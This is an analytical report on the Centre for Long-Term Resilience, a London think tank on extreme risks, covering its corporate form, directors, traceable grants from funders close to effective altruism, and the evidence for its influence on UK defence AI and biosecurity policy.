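# The Centre for Long-Term Resilience: funding, governance and links to effective altruism

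## What the Centre for Long-Term Resilience is and who runs it

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) is a think tank in London that advises governments, mainly the British government, on extreme risks, which it defines as high-impact threats with global reach. It works on artificial intelligence, biological threats such as engineered pandemics, and how governments manage risk in general. Nuclear weapons and extreme climate change also fit the definition, but they are outside its current work, according to CLTR's *About* page. Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther, both former officials at the Department for International Development, founded the organisation as Alpenglow, according to the EA Forum's entry *Centre for Long-Term Resilience*. It had fifteen employees in the year to November 2024, up from eight the year before.

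Much of CLTR's work is advising officials directly, and it also publishes research and gives evidence to Parliament. Founders Pledge's *Centre for Long-Term Resilience* credits it with contributing to the Ministry of Defence's AI strategy and the 2023 Biological Security Strategy. It also credits CLTR with helping to extend the horizon of the National Security Risk Assessment, the government's main ranking of threats, from two years to five. Founders Pledge advises entrepreneurs on their giving and recommends CLTR to them, so it has a reason to present CLTR's achievements favourably.

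Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. It has its own funders, charities and career advice. MacAskill, one of its founders, describes a community of people who have made helping others "a core part of their lives". Global poverty dominated its early years. Julian Hazell of Giving What We Can, a charity whose members pledge part of their income, told the University of Oxford (2022) that since 2014 it had widened its focus to include animal welfare and the long-term future.

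Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Longtermists often argue that future generations could vastly outnumber everyone alive now, so even a small cut in the risk of human extinction would matter a great deal. People who aren't longtermists can also want better pandemic defences, since a bad enough pandemic would kill people living today.

Funders close to the effective altruism movement provide some of CLTR's money, including a £4 million grant that Open Philanthropy recommended in *The Centre for Long-Term Resilience*. Several of CLTR's directors and staff have worked for the movement's organisations, and CLTR lists "some of the ideas of effective altruism" among its influences.

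### Legal form and public accounts

CLTR is the trading name of Alpenglow Group Limited (company number 12308171), a company limited by guarantee that dates from 11 November 2019. Such a company has no shareholders, and its members each promise a small fixed sum towards its debts if it closes. Many British non-profits take this form, but whether a company limited by guarantee can share out a surplus depends on its articles, which are its rulebook.

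Like every British company, Alpenglow Group must tell the public register, Companies House, who its directors are and who controls it, and must file accounts each year. Small companies must file a balance sheet and the number of employees, but they may keep the profit and loss account off the register and go without an audit. The register labels Alpenglow Group's accounts to 30 November 2024 "total exemption", which means they take the audit exemption. *Alpenglow Group Limited*, a summary by Endole, a firm that republishes company filings, lists £3.84 million in cash and £3.93 million in total assets, and leaves turnover blank. These figures are not enough to work out how much CLTR received that year, who gave it, or what it paid its chief executive.

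The Centre's liabilities almost equal its assets, leaving net assets of £272. The most likely explanation is that it records unspent grants as a liability, as organisations often do when they have received money for work they have not yet done. If so, most of the £3.84 million is grant money for later years, and the low net assets figure is not a sign of financial distress.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) is not a registered charity. It tells donors this on its website because gifts to it do not qualify for Gift Aid, the scheme through which charities reclaim income tax on donations. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, therefore does not supervise CLTR or publish its accounts. Charity law also limits political campaigning by charities, while no regulator imposes an equivalent limit on ordinary companies.

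The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) has to publish much less than a registered charity does. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a separate organisation with a similar name, is registered charity 1195079, and its trustees are listed on the Charity Commission's register. Its *Annual report and financial statements* (2024) contains six pages from the trustees on the year's work, three pages from independent auditors, a statement of income and spending by category, and eleven pages of notes. CLTR doesn't have to publish any of this. It partly fills the gap with annual reports on its activities and funders, though it decides what goes into them. The reports disclose more about funders than a charity would have to, since charities generally need not name their donors.

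### The board since 2019

Nine people have served as directors. The dates below come from Companies House's *ALPENGLOW GROUP LIMITED* and, for the changes in late 2024, from Endole.

| Director | Joined the board | Left the board |
|---|---|---|
| Angus Mercer | 11 November 2019 | |
| Niel Bowerman | 24 February 2020 | 5 February 2024 |
| Jade Leung | 6 March 2020 | 8 December 2022 |
| Cassidy Nelson | 6 March 2020 | 5 May 2023 |
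| Sophie Dannreuther | 18 December 2020 | 31 December 2024 |
| Richard Parr | 25 August 2023 | |
| Anna-Joy Rickard | 16 October 2023 | |
| Gabriella Overödder | 20 November 2024 | |
| Piers Millett | 20 November 2024 | |

Both founders came from government. Mercer trained as a lawyer and joined the senior management of a London public affairs consultancy, where his clients included the Gates Foundation and the Carnegie Corporation. According to CLTR's profile *Angus Mercer*, he then became head of external affairs at the Department for International Development and wrote speeches in the Secretary of State's office. According to *Sophie Dannreuther*, a profile from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Dannreuther worked in seven departments, most recently as a strategy consultant at the Cabinet Office, and co-founded HIPE, a civil service group that helps officials get the most impact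 from their careers. Mercer has been a research affiliate at the same centre, which is part of Cambridge University and studies threats to human survival.

The directors who joined them in early 2020 came from research and from effective altruism. Bowerman had the longest record in the movement. He started as a climate physicist and planned to advise governments or charities on climate, but changed course after attending a Giving What We Can event in Oxford, according to 80,000 Hours' *Niel Bowerman*. He co-founded the Centre for Effective Altruism, the movement's main community organisation, and was assistant director of the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre on extinction risks with close ties to the movement. By January 2024 he had spent six years at 80,000 Hours, the movement's careers advice charity, according to *Announcing Niel Bowerman as the next CEO of 80,000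 Hours* (2024), so he worked there throughout his four years on CLTR's board. The charity chose him as chief executive that month (Wiblin, 2024). He left CLTR's board within weeks, and the timing suggests that the new job was the reason. He still headed the charity in April 2026, according to 80,000 Hours' *Meet the team*.

Leung has worked in research, industry and government. She helped to found the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group that began inside the Future of Humanity Institute, and finished an Oxford doctorate on AI governance in 2019. She worked for OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, from 2021 to 2023, first as an adviser and later as governance lead, according to Tech.eu's *Former OpenAI policy adviser appointed UK Prime Minister's AI adviser* (2025). An OECD profile, *Jade Leung*, also lists her as a partner at Apollo Projects and an adviser to several start-ups.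 For at least eleven months, and perhaps nearly two years, she was both a director of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which advises ministers on AI, and an employee of a leading AI company. That is an ordinary conflict of interest of the kind boards exist to handle, regardless of her views on effective altruism.

Jade Leung is now the best-known of the former directors. She became chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, and in August 2025 she also became the Prime Minister's AI adviser, which the government announced in *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser*. The institute still listed her in both posts in June 2026. She had left CLTR's board before the institute was created in 2023, but her career is still one that critics have in mind when they complain of movement between effective altruist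 circles and Whitehall.

Nelson gave her occupation to Companies House as "research scholar". She stepped down as a director in May 2023, leaving the board that oversees CLTR's management, and by the spring of 2024 CLTR's *Our Team* page listed her in a management role, as head of biosecurity policy.

After her departure, CLTR had only three directors for sixteen weeks in 2023: the two founders who ran it and Bowerman, the only outsider. Parr joined the board in August and Rickard in October. Parr was a strategic adviser to the Good Food Institute Europe, a non-profit that promotes alternatives to conventional meat, a cause effective altruist donors have also supported. He is also an officer of two other companies, Deeper Analysis Ltd and Longview INC. Ltd. The latter's name is not evidence of a link with Longview Philanthropy, which is discussed below. Rickard led work on the Sahel at the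 Tony Blair Institute, the former Prime Minister's policy organisation, and described herself to Companies House as a foreign policy adviser.

The appointments of November 2024 included Overödder and Millett. Overödder had been executive director of Effective Altruism Sweden and a contractor for both the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, according to CLTR's profile *Gabriella Overödder*. Before that she was a sustainability consultant. She joined CLTR in December 2021 as operations manager and later became chief of staff. Millett is a biosecurity specialist who co-wrote *Future Proof*, the 2021 report that set out CLTR's proposals for British resilience. Leung and Nelson also worked on the report. Its lead authors were Angus Mercer, Sophie Dannreuther and Toby Ord, the Oxford philosopher who co-founded Giving What We Can.

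In December 2020 the board had two founders and three outsiders, who included a co-founder of the Centre for Effective Altruism and a co-founder of GovAI. By February 2024 the outsiders were Parr and Rickard, neither of whom had come to the board from an organisation of that kind. Since the start of 2025 the board has consisted of Mercer, Overödder, Parr, Rickard and Millett. Overödder is the only member whose past employers have effective altruism in their names, and she sits on the board as an employee. The board's ties to the movement are looser than they were in 2020, though Millett's work with the *Future Proof* group makes it hard to describe the current outsiders as unconnected to the circle in which CLTR began.

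### The present leadership and the limits of the board

Mercer remains chief executive. Hamish Hobbs is director of AI policy, according to GovAI's *Hamish Hobbs*. He has advised the Prime Minister of Australia and the British government's Office for AI, and was a research scholar at the Future of Humanity Institute. He then worked for Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors and is close to effective altruism. Longview placed him inside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, to lead a project on how member states could manage long-term, extreme risks, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Hamish Hobbs*. A private philanthropic body was thus paying for policy advice inside an intergovernmental one, an arrangement somewhat like CLTR's own.

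Nelson leads on biosecurity and James Ginns on risk management. Ginns was chief risk officer of the airline Cathay Pacific and held other senior jobs at the Swire Group. His non-profit work included managing a United Nations centre for Vietnamese refugees in Hong Kong, according to CLTR's announcement, *CLTR appoints James Ginns as Head of Risk Management Policy*. He has since become a research affiliate of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Jess Whittlestone, now a senior adviser, ran AI policy from March 2022. She had been deputy director of a programme on the future of AI at Cambridge, and had advised two government units, the Office for AI and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. When CLTR hired her, its team was just the two founders, and it planned to grow to six people by the summer, according to Longterm Wiki's copy of *CLTR announces first two hires beyond the founding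 team*.

Two of the five directors, Mercer and Overödder, are therefore also staff. The other three can outvote them. Under company law, directors must use independent judgement and declare any interest they have in the company's dealings. The board can dismiss the chief executive, set the budget, turn down a grant whose terms it dislikes, and demand to see how the money was spent. Mixed boards are common among companies, but charities usually keep the roles apart. At the Center on Long-Term Risk (2023), for example, the trustees are unpaid and review senior managers' salaries every year. At CLTR, the chief executive and his chief of staff sit on the board that would review their own salaries, so this check works only if they stand aside from the review.

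British law makes companies name anyone who holds more than a quarter of the votes, can appoint or remove most of the directors, or has significant influence in some other way. Endole lists two such people at Alpenglow Group. Dannreuther was one until she left at the end of 2024, and Overödder became one on the day she joined the board. If Overödder's control takes the usual form, a share of the members' votes, she has a large say in whether the outside directors keep their seats, even though they supervise her as an employee.

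No board could fully check CLTR's influence, however its members were chosen. Directors see what CLTR sends to officials but not what the officials would have done without it, so they must rely largely on the staff's own account. They also can't easily notice a premise that everyone in the room accepts, such as the view that AI is among the gravest threats a government faces. An outsider such as Rickard, who comes from foreign policy, is better placed to question that premise than a director who helped write *Future Proof*. Any record of her or anyone else doing so would be in the board's minutes, which companies do not have to publish.

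## Who has funded it, and how much

CLTR's filed accounts leave out its income, so the best evidence of who funds it is the grants that can be traced, which total about $13 million for 2021 to 2025. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave about 40% of that total, mostly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a grant programme he largely finances. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, gave another 39%. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna.

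Most of the amounts in the table come from the funders themselves. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) publishes a list after each round, and the table uses *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021), *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021), the list for the second half of 2023 (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023), *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) and *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). The Future of Life Institute's *Centre for Long-Term Resilience (Alpenglow Group Limited)* (2023) confirms its own grant. The 2022 amounts and the smaller 2021 amounts come from the EA Forum (2021) entry on CLTR, which relies partly on CLTR's 2022 annual report. The Sentinel Bio figure is the least certain, because it is not supported here by an announcement from the funder or CLTR. A dash marks a detail that the source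 does not give.

| Funder | Date | Amount | Purpose | Receiving charity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund | First half of 2021 | $1,013,000 | General support | Centre for Effective Altruism |
| Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund | May 2021 | $100,000 | – | – |
| Jaan Tallinn, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund | Second half of 2021 | $885,000 | General support | Centre for Effective Altruism |
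| Survival and Flourishing Fund | First half of 2022 | About $908,000 | – | – |
| Powoki Foundation | By 2022 | $100,000 | – | – |
| Unnamed private foundation | By 2022 | Over £1 million | – | – |
| Future of Life Institute | Second half of 2023 | $769,000 | General support | Founders Pledge |
| Jaan Tallinn, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund | Second half of 2023 | $577,000 | General support | Founders Pledge |
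| Jaan Tallinn, through Lightspeed Grants | Second half of 2023 | $226,500 | General support | Founders Pledge |
| Open Philanthropy | August 2024 | £4,000,000 (about $5.12 million) over three years | General support | – |
| Open Philanthropy, match funding | August 2024 | Up to £3,000,000 | – | – |
| Jaan Tallinn, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund | Second half of 2024 | $1,083,000 | General support | Founders Pledge, Inc. |
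| Jaan Tallinn, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2025 | $565,000, of which $38,000 is match funding | General support | Founders Pledge, Inc. |
| Sentinel Bio | 2025 | $400,000 (reported) | – | – |

Every grant with a stated purpose is for general support, so CLTR may spend it on any of its work. The SFF amounts are recommendations, and the fund warns that a few in each round may never become grants. The company dates from November 2019, but the table lists nothing from before 2021, so it does not show how the founders paid for their first year.

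### Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund

SFF chooses its grantees by a method it calls the S-Process. It recruits a panel of evaluators, six in the early rounds and twelve in 2024 and 2025. Each evaluator estimates how much good an extra dollar would do for every applicant at each level of funding. An evaluator might think the first $200,000 for a think tank very valuable and the next $200,000 much less so. In the version SFF described in 2023, an algorithm then cycles through the evaluators, giving out money on each one's behalf where that person estimated it would do the most good. The evaluators discuss the results and revise their estimates. Tallinn decides how much weight each evaluator gets and can adjust the final amounts.

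The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) says its method generally favours projects that at least one evaluator is excited to fund. A large SFF grant therefore shows that at least one evaluator rated CLTR highly, but not that the panel as a whole did. CLTR's grant was the third largest on the list in the first half of 2021, and again in 2024. In 2024 the fund had a main panel and two smaller ones concerned with fairness and freedom, and 96% of CLTR's grant came from the main panel. The main panel's publicly named members included Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, but SFF did not publish how each member rated CLTR.

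CLTR received nothing in the first half of 2023, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023). The $829,000 attributed to SFF's round in the second half of the year consists of $769,000 from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology and one of the round's two funders, and $60,000 that the round recommended from Tallinn. The institute's $769,000 is also cited separately, so adding it to the $829,000 would count it twice.

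The total for the round was $1,572,500, so even $829,000 is too low. Before the round ended, SFF had awarded CLTR $577,000 as a "speculation grant", its term for an advance. Under the fund's rules, an advance larger than the final recommendation replaces that recommendation, so Tallinn's contribution was $577,000, not $60,000. He gave another $226,500 through Lightspeed Grants, a programme that ran at the same time with different evaluators.

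The Survival and Flourishing Fund reports $2.51 million in grants beyond what the round recommended, and the grants on its list add up to that figure only if CLTR's extra $517,000 is included. This is evidence against the other possible reading of the rule, in which the advance counted against the whole $829,000 and the round's total would be $1,055,500.

*Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (2025) reports that Tallinn's donations funded $51 million of grants in 2024. The amount CLTR received from that year's SFF round was equal to about 2% of that total. If Tallinn stopped funding CLTR, his portfolio would change little, but CLTR would lose one of its two main funders.

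### The charities that passed the money on

CLTR isn't a charity, and some donors need to give to one for tax or legal reasons, so SFF's grants reach it through a receiving charity. This was the Centre for Effective Altruism for both 2021 grants, and Founders Pledge by late 2023. In its lists for 2024 and 2025, SFF names Founders Pledge, Inc., the group's American non-profit.

Neither charity was the donor, so counting either as a funder would count the same money twice. The arrangement with the Centre for Effective Altruism is still a documented link to the movement, particularly because Niel Bowerman, then on CLTR's board, had co-founded that charity. The Survival and Flourishing Fund used the Centre for Effective Altruism in the same way for other grantees in 2021, including GovAI, so the arrangement was not a special favour to CLTR.

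Founders Pledge, which recommends CLTR to donors, has ties to both of CLTR's main funders. It has received money from Open Philanthropy, which recommended a $2.25 million grant to it in February 2023 as part of "growing and empowering the EA community". It also handles Tallinn's grants to CLTR and has a profile of him on its website.

### Open Philanthropy's grant and the match

The largest grant CLTR is known to have received is £4 million over three years from Open Philanthropy. It comes to £1.33 million a year, or about £89,000 for each of the fifteen people CLTR employed in 2024, which would probably cover most of the payroll. If Open Philanthropy paid much of it early, the grant may also explain much of the £3.84 million in cash that CLTR held that November, three months after the award. Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna give, also lists this grant, but it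 is the same money.

On top of its £4 million grant, Open Philanthropy promised to match what CLTR raises from other donors, pound for pound, up to £3 million. If CLTR raises the full £3 million, the total will be £10 million, of which £7 million (70%) will come from Open Philanthropy.

If other donors give *x* million pounds, up to a limit of 3, Open Philanthropy gives 4 + *x* million, and its share of the total is (4 + *x*) / (4 + 2*x*). Above that limit, Open Philanthropy's contribution stays at £7 million and only the other donors' part grows. The last column shows the share Open Philanthropy would have had if it had made the £4 million grant without offering a match.

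| Other donors give | Open Philanthropy gives | Total | Open Philanthropy's share | Its share with no match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £0 | £4 million | £4 million | 100% | 100% |
| £1 million | £5 million | £6 million | 83% | 80% |
| £2 million | £6 million | £8 million | 75% | 67% |
| £3 million | £7 million | £10 million | 70% | 57% |
| £7 million | £7 million | £14 million | 50% | 36% |

The match gives CLTR a strong reason to look for donors, since Open Philanthropy adds a pound for every pound CLTR raises elsewhere. It also gives donors a reason to choose CLTR over a charity with no match. Open Philanthropy's share of the funding falls as others give, but slowly, because its own contribution rises by the same amount and its £4 million lead stays the same until the match runs out. Other donors would have to give £7 million to draw level, compared with £4 million without the match. The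 match therefore leaves CLTR with more money but, for any given amount raised elsewhere, more dependent on Open Philanthropy.

This comparison assumes that the other donors would have given the same amount anyway. If the match persuades them to give, it does more for CLTR's independence than the last column shows. Suppose CLTR would raise nothing from other donors without the match and £3 million with it. Open Philanthropy's share then drops from 100% to 70%, and CLTR has new supporters it can go back to when the grant ends.

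It isn't clear how far that has happened. Open Philanthropy does not state on its grant page how much of the match CLTR has drawn, whose gifts were matched, or whether gifts from existing supporters qualify. SFF's firm grants of 2024 and 2025 and the reported Sentinel Bio grant come to about $2 million, or £1.5 million at the exchange rate Open Philanthropy used for the match. If they all qualified, CLTR could have drawn half of the match largely through gifts from a donor who had supported it since 2021.

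In 2025 SFF also began offering matches. Tallinn promised to match outside gifts to CLTR dollar for dollar, up to $38,000, if they arrived by 30 September 2026. This was only 7% of CLTR's 2025 award, and the rest did not require it to find new donors. GovAI, however, took $696,000 of its $756,000 as a match, at 25 cents for each dollar raised, so it needed about $2.8 million from other donors to collect the full amount. SFF says the programme's aims include "diversifying the funding landscape" and making grantees more independent, and applicants who accepted a match got a boost in the evaluation. Tallinn had also written about an experiment to get applicants to "fundraise more widely", because demand for SFF's money was so high.

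### How much comes from funders close to effective altruism

Any estimate of this share depends on how one classifies the funders. Here, a funder counts as close to effective altruism if it is part of one of the movement's organisations or has paid for the movement's own work, such as community building or careers advice. Its donors' beliefs do not affect the classification.

The Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund counts as an effective altruist funder because it is one of the movement's own funds. Open Philanthropy and Tallinn count because they have spent money on growing the community. Tallinn gave $699,000 to the Infrastructure Fund in the second half of 2021 and $117,000 to the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2025.

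The Future of Life Institute is a borderline case. Tallinn co-founded it, according to Founders Pledge's *Jaan Tallinn*, and it shares effective altruism's concern with extreme risks. But the four groups it supported in the SFF round of late 2023 were all research or policy organisations, and CLTR got half of the money. The Powoki Foundation and Sentinel Bio also fund work on some of the same risks, though many people who worry about pandemics are not effective altruists. The unnamed foundation seems the most distant from the movement, since its main interests were impact investing, social responsibility and low- and middle-income countries, according to the EA Forum's account of CLTR's annual report.

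The traceable grants add up to $12.99 million, excluding match funding, counting the 2022 SFF grant as Tallinn's and converting the unnamed foundation's £1 million at $1.28 to the pound. Tallinn gave $5.22 million, Open Philanthropy $5.12 million and the Infrastructure Fund $0.1 million, which together make up 80% of the total. The share rises to 86% with the Future of Life Institute included, and to 90% with Powoki and Sentinel Bio as well. Nearly all of the 80% comes from Tallinn and Open Philanthropy, so CLTR's dependence on a few very rich people is at least as striking as its dependence on the effective altruism movement.

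Up to the end of 2023, Tallinn provided about 62% of the traceable money and Open Philanthropy provided none. Since August 2024, Open Philanthropy has provided 72% of the money granted and Tallinn 23%, although Open Philanthropy's grant has to last until 2027 and other donors may still add to the total. The two sources are also less separate than they were. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists Moskovitz alongside Tallinn as a funder of its 2026 round.

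These percentages are probably somewhat too high, because funders close to effective altruism tend to publish their grants and many other donors do not. A list made from public announcements would miss private gifts from entrepreneurs who followed Founders Pledge's recommendation, for example. No government or company appears among the traceable funders, but that is weak evidence that none has paid CLTR, since a grantmaker's database would not include consultancy fees or government contracts. CLTR's own reports help only after a delay. According to Longterm Wiki, it published its annual report for 2023 in November 2024.

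Only a large amount of missing income would change the overall picture. For the share from funders close to effective altruism to fall to half, CLTR would need to have received another $7.9 million from donors with no such ties, or $9.4 million if the Future of Life Institute counts as close. Either sum is more than Open Philanthropy's entire three-year grant, and large for such a small organisation. Smaller omissions are quite possible, and a few million dollars in missing income from donors without such ties would lower the share to around two-thirds.

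## The case its supporters make

CLTR's supporters argue that governments neglect rare but severe risks, that few donors fund work on them, and that a handful of experts can therefore improve policy very cheaply.

Covid-19 is their best example. The government had long ranked a pandemic among the gravest risks to the country, but it planned for an illness resembling influenza, according to the Cabinet Office's *About the National Risk Register*. The 2017 edition of the register, which is the public version of the National Security Risk Assessment, estimated that a new disease other than influenza would cause up to 100 deaths, according to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *Response to the National Risk Register 2023* (2023). Covid-19 cost the government an estimated £376 billion, a figure from the UK Biological Security Strategy cited in *Response to the UK Government's refreshed Biological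 Security Strategy (BSS)* (Rose, Nelson and colleagues, 2023). An outside expert who had persuaded the government to correct its 2017 estimate would have been very valuable.

Supporters also point out that better preparation might cost little. In *Written evidence (RSK0033)*, Ord proposed eight new units in government departments to take charge of risks, each with two to six civil servants. At £100,000 each, the maximum of 48 people would cost just under £5 million a year. The units would pay for themselves if they cut the yearly chance of another £376 billion pandemic by about 1 in 75,000. The argument for an outside adviser is similar. The government put its spending on biological security at £1.5 billion a year in 2023. Advice that made this spending 1% more effective would be worth £15 million a year, eleven times what Open Philanthropy gives CLTR annually. Both calculations assume an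 effect that nobody has measured, and no one could detect a 1 in 75,000 change by counting pandemics. The practical test is whether CLTR has changed policy.

### CLTR's account of itself

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience describes itself as "independent and non-partisan" and promises the government "genuinely impartial thinking". It says its founders set it up because immediate political issues keep drawing policymakers away from long-term ones. It offers officials "extra hands" and compares spending on resilience to buying insurance.

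Besides effective altruism, CLTR says it has been influenced by the academic study of global catastrophic and existential risk, risk management in private companies, social justice, and policy work on technology, the civil service and global health. The academic field overlaps with effective altruism more than this list suggests, since the Future of Humanity Institute was prominent in both. The influence of private companies is easier to see in CLTR's work, which has repeatedly recommended the "three lines" model, in which one group of staff manages a risk, a second oversees them and a third checks both independently.

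CLTR says the main idea it takes from effective altruism is to work on problems that are important, neglected and tractable. A problem is important if solving it would do a lot of good, neglected if few people already work on it or little money already goes to it, and tractable if more effort would make a real difference. The invented figures below show how the three combine, assuming that benefits rise in proportion to spending.

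| | Problem A | Problem B |
|---|---|---|
| Harm each year | £10 billion | £1 billion |
| Spending on it now | £1 billion | £5 million |
| Share of the harm that doubling the spending would remove | 10% | 10% |
| Harm that another £1 million would remove | £1 million | £20 million |

Problem A is ten times as large as Problem B, but an extra £1 million raises spending on A by only 0.1%, compared with 20% for B. The money therefore does twenty times as much good on Problem B. That advantage would disappear if Problem B were so hard to solve that doubling the spending on it removed only 0.5% of its harm.

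Tractability is the hardest of the three to establish for a think tank, because it depends on whether officials act on advice. A subject can also become less neglected. AI risk was less neglected in Whitehall after the government set up what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023 than it had been when CLTR began.

### The Founders Pledge profile

Founders Pledge made the fullest outside case for CLTR in a profile published in August 2023. It pointed to Britain's permanent seat on the UN Security Council, the main AI companies' offices in London, and the research centres on extreme risks in Oxford and Cambridge, and argued that other countries might copy a policy that worked in Britain. It also cited CLTR's "proven track record", giving as examples the defence AI strategy, the Biological Security Strategy and the changes to the National Security Risk Assessment.

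CLTR then had nine staff and wanted fifteen by 2025. Founders Pledge said more money would pay for advice to policymakers, research reports and a stronger network of political contacts. CLTR grew as planned, but the plan set no policy goal, such as a new law or a funded programme, that donors could later use to judge whether the growth had been worthwhile.

The evidence in the profile is thin. For the two strategies, Founders Pledge links to government documents and to CLTR's own posts about how far the government had followed its advice. It doesn't quote any officials or estimate how likely each change would have been without CLTR. Founders Pledge also has links to effective altruism and has passed grants on to CLTR, so it is not a detached assessor. Government documents are a better test of CLTR's influence.

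### The longer horizon for national risks

The claim about the National Security Risk Assessment has the least support. The government lengthened the assessment's horizon from two years to five, but only for non-malicious risks such as accidents and natural hazards. It still assesses malicious risks over two years, according to the Cabinet Office. The change therefore covers a natural pandemic but not the deliberate release of an engineered virus, one of the dangers CLTR most wants governments to prepare for.

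The Cabinet Office credits the new method to an outside review it commissioned in 2021, which the Royal Academy of Engineering's *National Security Risk Assessment Methodology Review* describes, and to a House of Lords inquiry into risk planning. It doesn't mention CLTR. CLTR could have had some influence through the Lords, since Ord gave evidence to the inquiry and Rose and her co-authors refer to their own submission. But the committee received 99 written submissions and heard 85 witnesses, according to *Government responds to Select Committee report considering risk assessment and risk planning*, from the Cambridge infrastructure research centre CSIC.

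Looking further ahead also had a precedent, since the original version of the assessment covered twenty years, according to the UK Government's *Fact Sheet 2*. In its 2023 response to the register, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) welcomed the five-year horizon but did not claim any part in it. Founders Pledge also credits CLTR with contributing to a new exercise on chronic risks, which are slow-building problems rather than sudden emergencies. The Cabinet Office confirms that the government was setting up such an exercise but does not name CLTR.

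### Extreme risks in the defence AI strategy

The evidence on defence is better. The *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022) commits the Ministry of Defence to considering "extreme and even existential risks" when it develops security policy on AI. The phrase appears in both the executive summary and the chapter on global security. In *The UK Defence AI Strategy*, Whittlestone, Cooke and colleagues report that they commented on parts of earlier drafts of the ministry's strategy, and they list this commitment first among four that reflect their recommendations. The other three concern safety checks, international leadership, and new ways of testing AI systems.

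"Existential risk" is a term from their own research field and an unusual one for a defence ministry, so their comments may well be why the ministry used it. The ministry seems more likely to have made the other three undertakings without their comments, since it was already following similar work by NATO, the United States and France, and any armed force has reason to want weapons that work reliably.

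CLTR also shares the credit with two other organisations. Of the seven people who wrote that account, one worked for CLTR, five for the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and one for GovAI. The CLTR author, Jess Whittlestone, had joined only in March 2022, three months before the ministry published the strategy, so some of the work may date from her time at Cambridge. Founders Pledge describes the advice as CLTR's and doesn't mention the other two organisations' part in it.

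It is not clear that the wording changed what the ministry did. None of the strategy's four immediate priorities is specifically about extreme risks. Whittlestone and colleagues could not see how the ministry would spot such risks in practice, and proposed a specialist advisory panel, which they offered to support. A year later CLTR was still complaining that AI was missing from the acute risks in the National Risk Register.

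### The Biological Security Strategy

CLTR's best-supported claim is about biosecurity. The government announced in March 2021 that it would refresh its biosecurity strategy, three months before Ord, Mercer and their co-authors published *Future Proof*. CLTR therefore did not prompt the new strategy, but it had an opportunity to influence the contents. According to Rose and colleagues, it answered a public call for evidence and then took part in a series of roundtables with the Cabinet Office's biological security team.

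The call for evidence drew 61 responses on behalf of 118 people and organisations. The UK Government's *Biological Security Strategy* (2022) summarises them, and was published a year before the strategy itself. Readers can use the summary to compare the commitments that CLTR and its partners say reflect their advice with what respondents as a whole had asked for.

| Commitment in the 2023 strategy | What respondents had asked for in 2022 |
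|---|---|
| A lead minister and a senior official responsible for biosecurity | 31% supported a single accountable role or body |
| Outside audit by an expert advisory board | Not among the themes officials reported |
| Surveillance that can detect unknown pathogens | Better early warning and surveillance |
| A Biosecurity Leadership Council to bring in outside experts | More use of forums that draw on outside expertise |
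| Regular testing of the country's defences | Regular monitoring and evaluation of the strategy |

Most of these ideas had many other backers. About two-thirds of the respondents who answered the question on a single accountable lead were in favour. They made up only 31% of all respondents because 54% skipped the question. The government would probably have adopted something like the lead minister, the surveillance and the council without CLTR.

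Outside audit is the most persuasive case of CLTR's influence among the three policies. It is the third of the "three lines", and *Future Proof* had recommended it two years earlier. Officials did not report it as a common request, and CLTR had direct access to the team writing the strategy. But the three-lines model is standard in large companies, and officials could have found it there.

CLTR did not get everything it wanted. Rose and colleagues asked for measurable targets by September 2023 and a formal commitment to pursue rules on screening orders for synthetic DNA, which someone could use to build a dangerous pathogen. They also doubted whether the £1.5 billion a year was new money. CLTR published these doubts while otherwise praising the strategy, which is modest evidence that it does not simply flatter the officials it advises.

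By 2025 the UK government had appointed a lead minister and an expert unit, developed the Biothreats Radar, which monitors emerging biological threats, and launched a consortium on microbial forensics, according to its *UK Biological Security Strategy Implementation Report*. CLTR's strongest claim to some of the credit is for the lead minister's appointment. CLTR welcomed the Radar in 2023 but did not list it among the commitments that reflected its advice.

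Ministers published a further progress report, the UK Government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), in July 2026. By then Labour was carrying out a strategy that the Conservatives had written. That fits CLTR's description of itself as non-partisan, but biosecurity appeals to both parties, and the strategy's survival is weak evidence of who shaped it.

### Standing outside the movement

Supporters can also point to the organisations that choose to work with CLTR. In 2023 it produced a report on AI risk with the security centre of the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. It helped the Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how Whitehall works, with a report on managing extreme risks. It has also given oral evidence to Parliament's joint committee on national security strategy. In January 2023 Lord Browne urged the House of Lords to consider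 CLTR's response to the government's new resilience plan, according to Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023). He singled out its proposal for an international forum on resilience.

The Turing report is the strongest of these as evidence of CLTR's reputation, because a national institute put its name to the work. Partnerships with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk are weaker evidence, since CLTR's founders and several of its staff have been affiliated with that centre. But even the Turing report shows only that specialists outside effective altruism thought CLTR competent and its subject worth studying. Researchers who think extreme risks get too much attention would be unlikely to co-write a report about them, so willing partners can't show whether CLTR has its priorities right.

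## The criticism of effective altruist influence, and how far it applies

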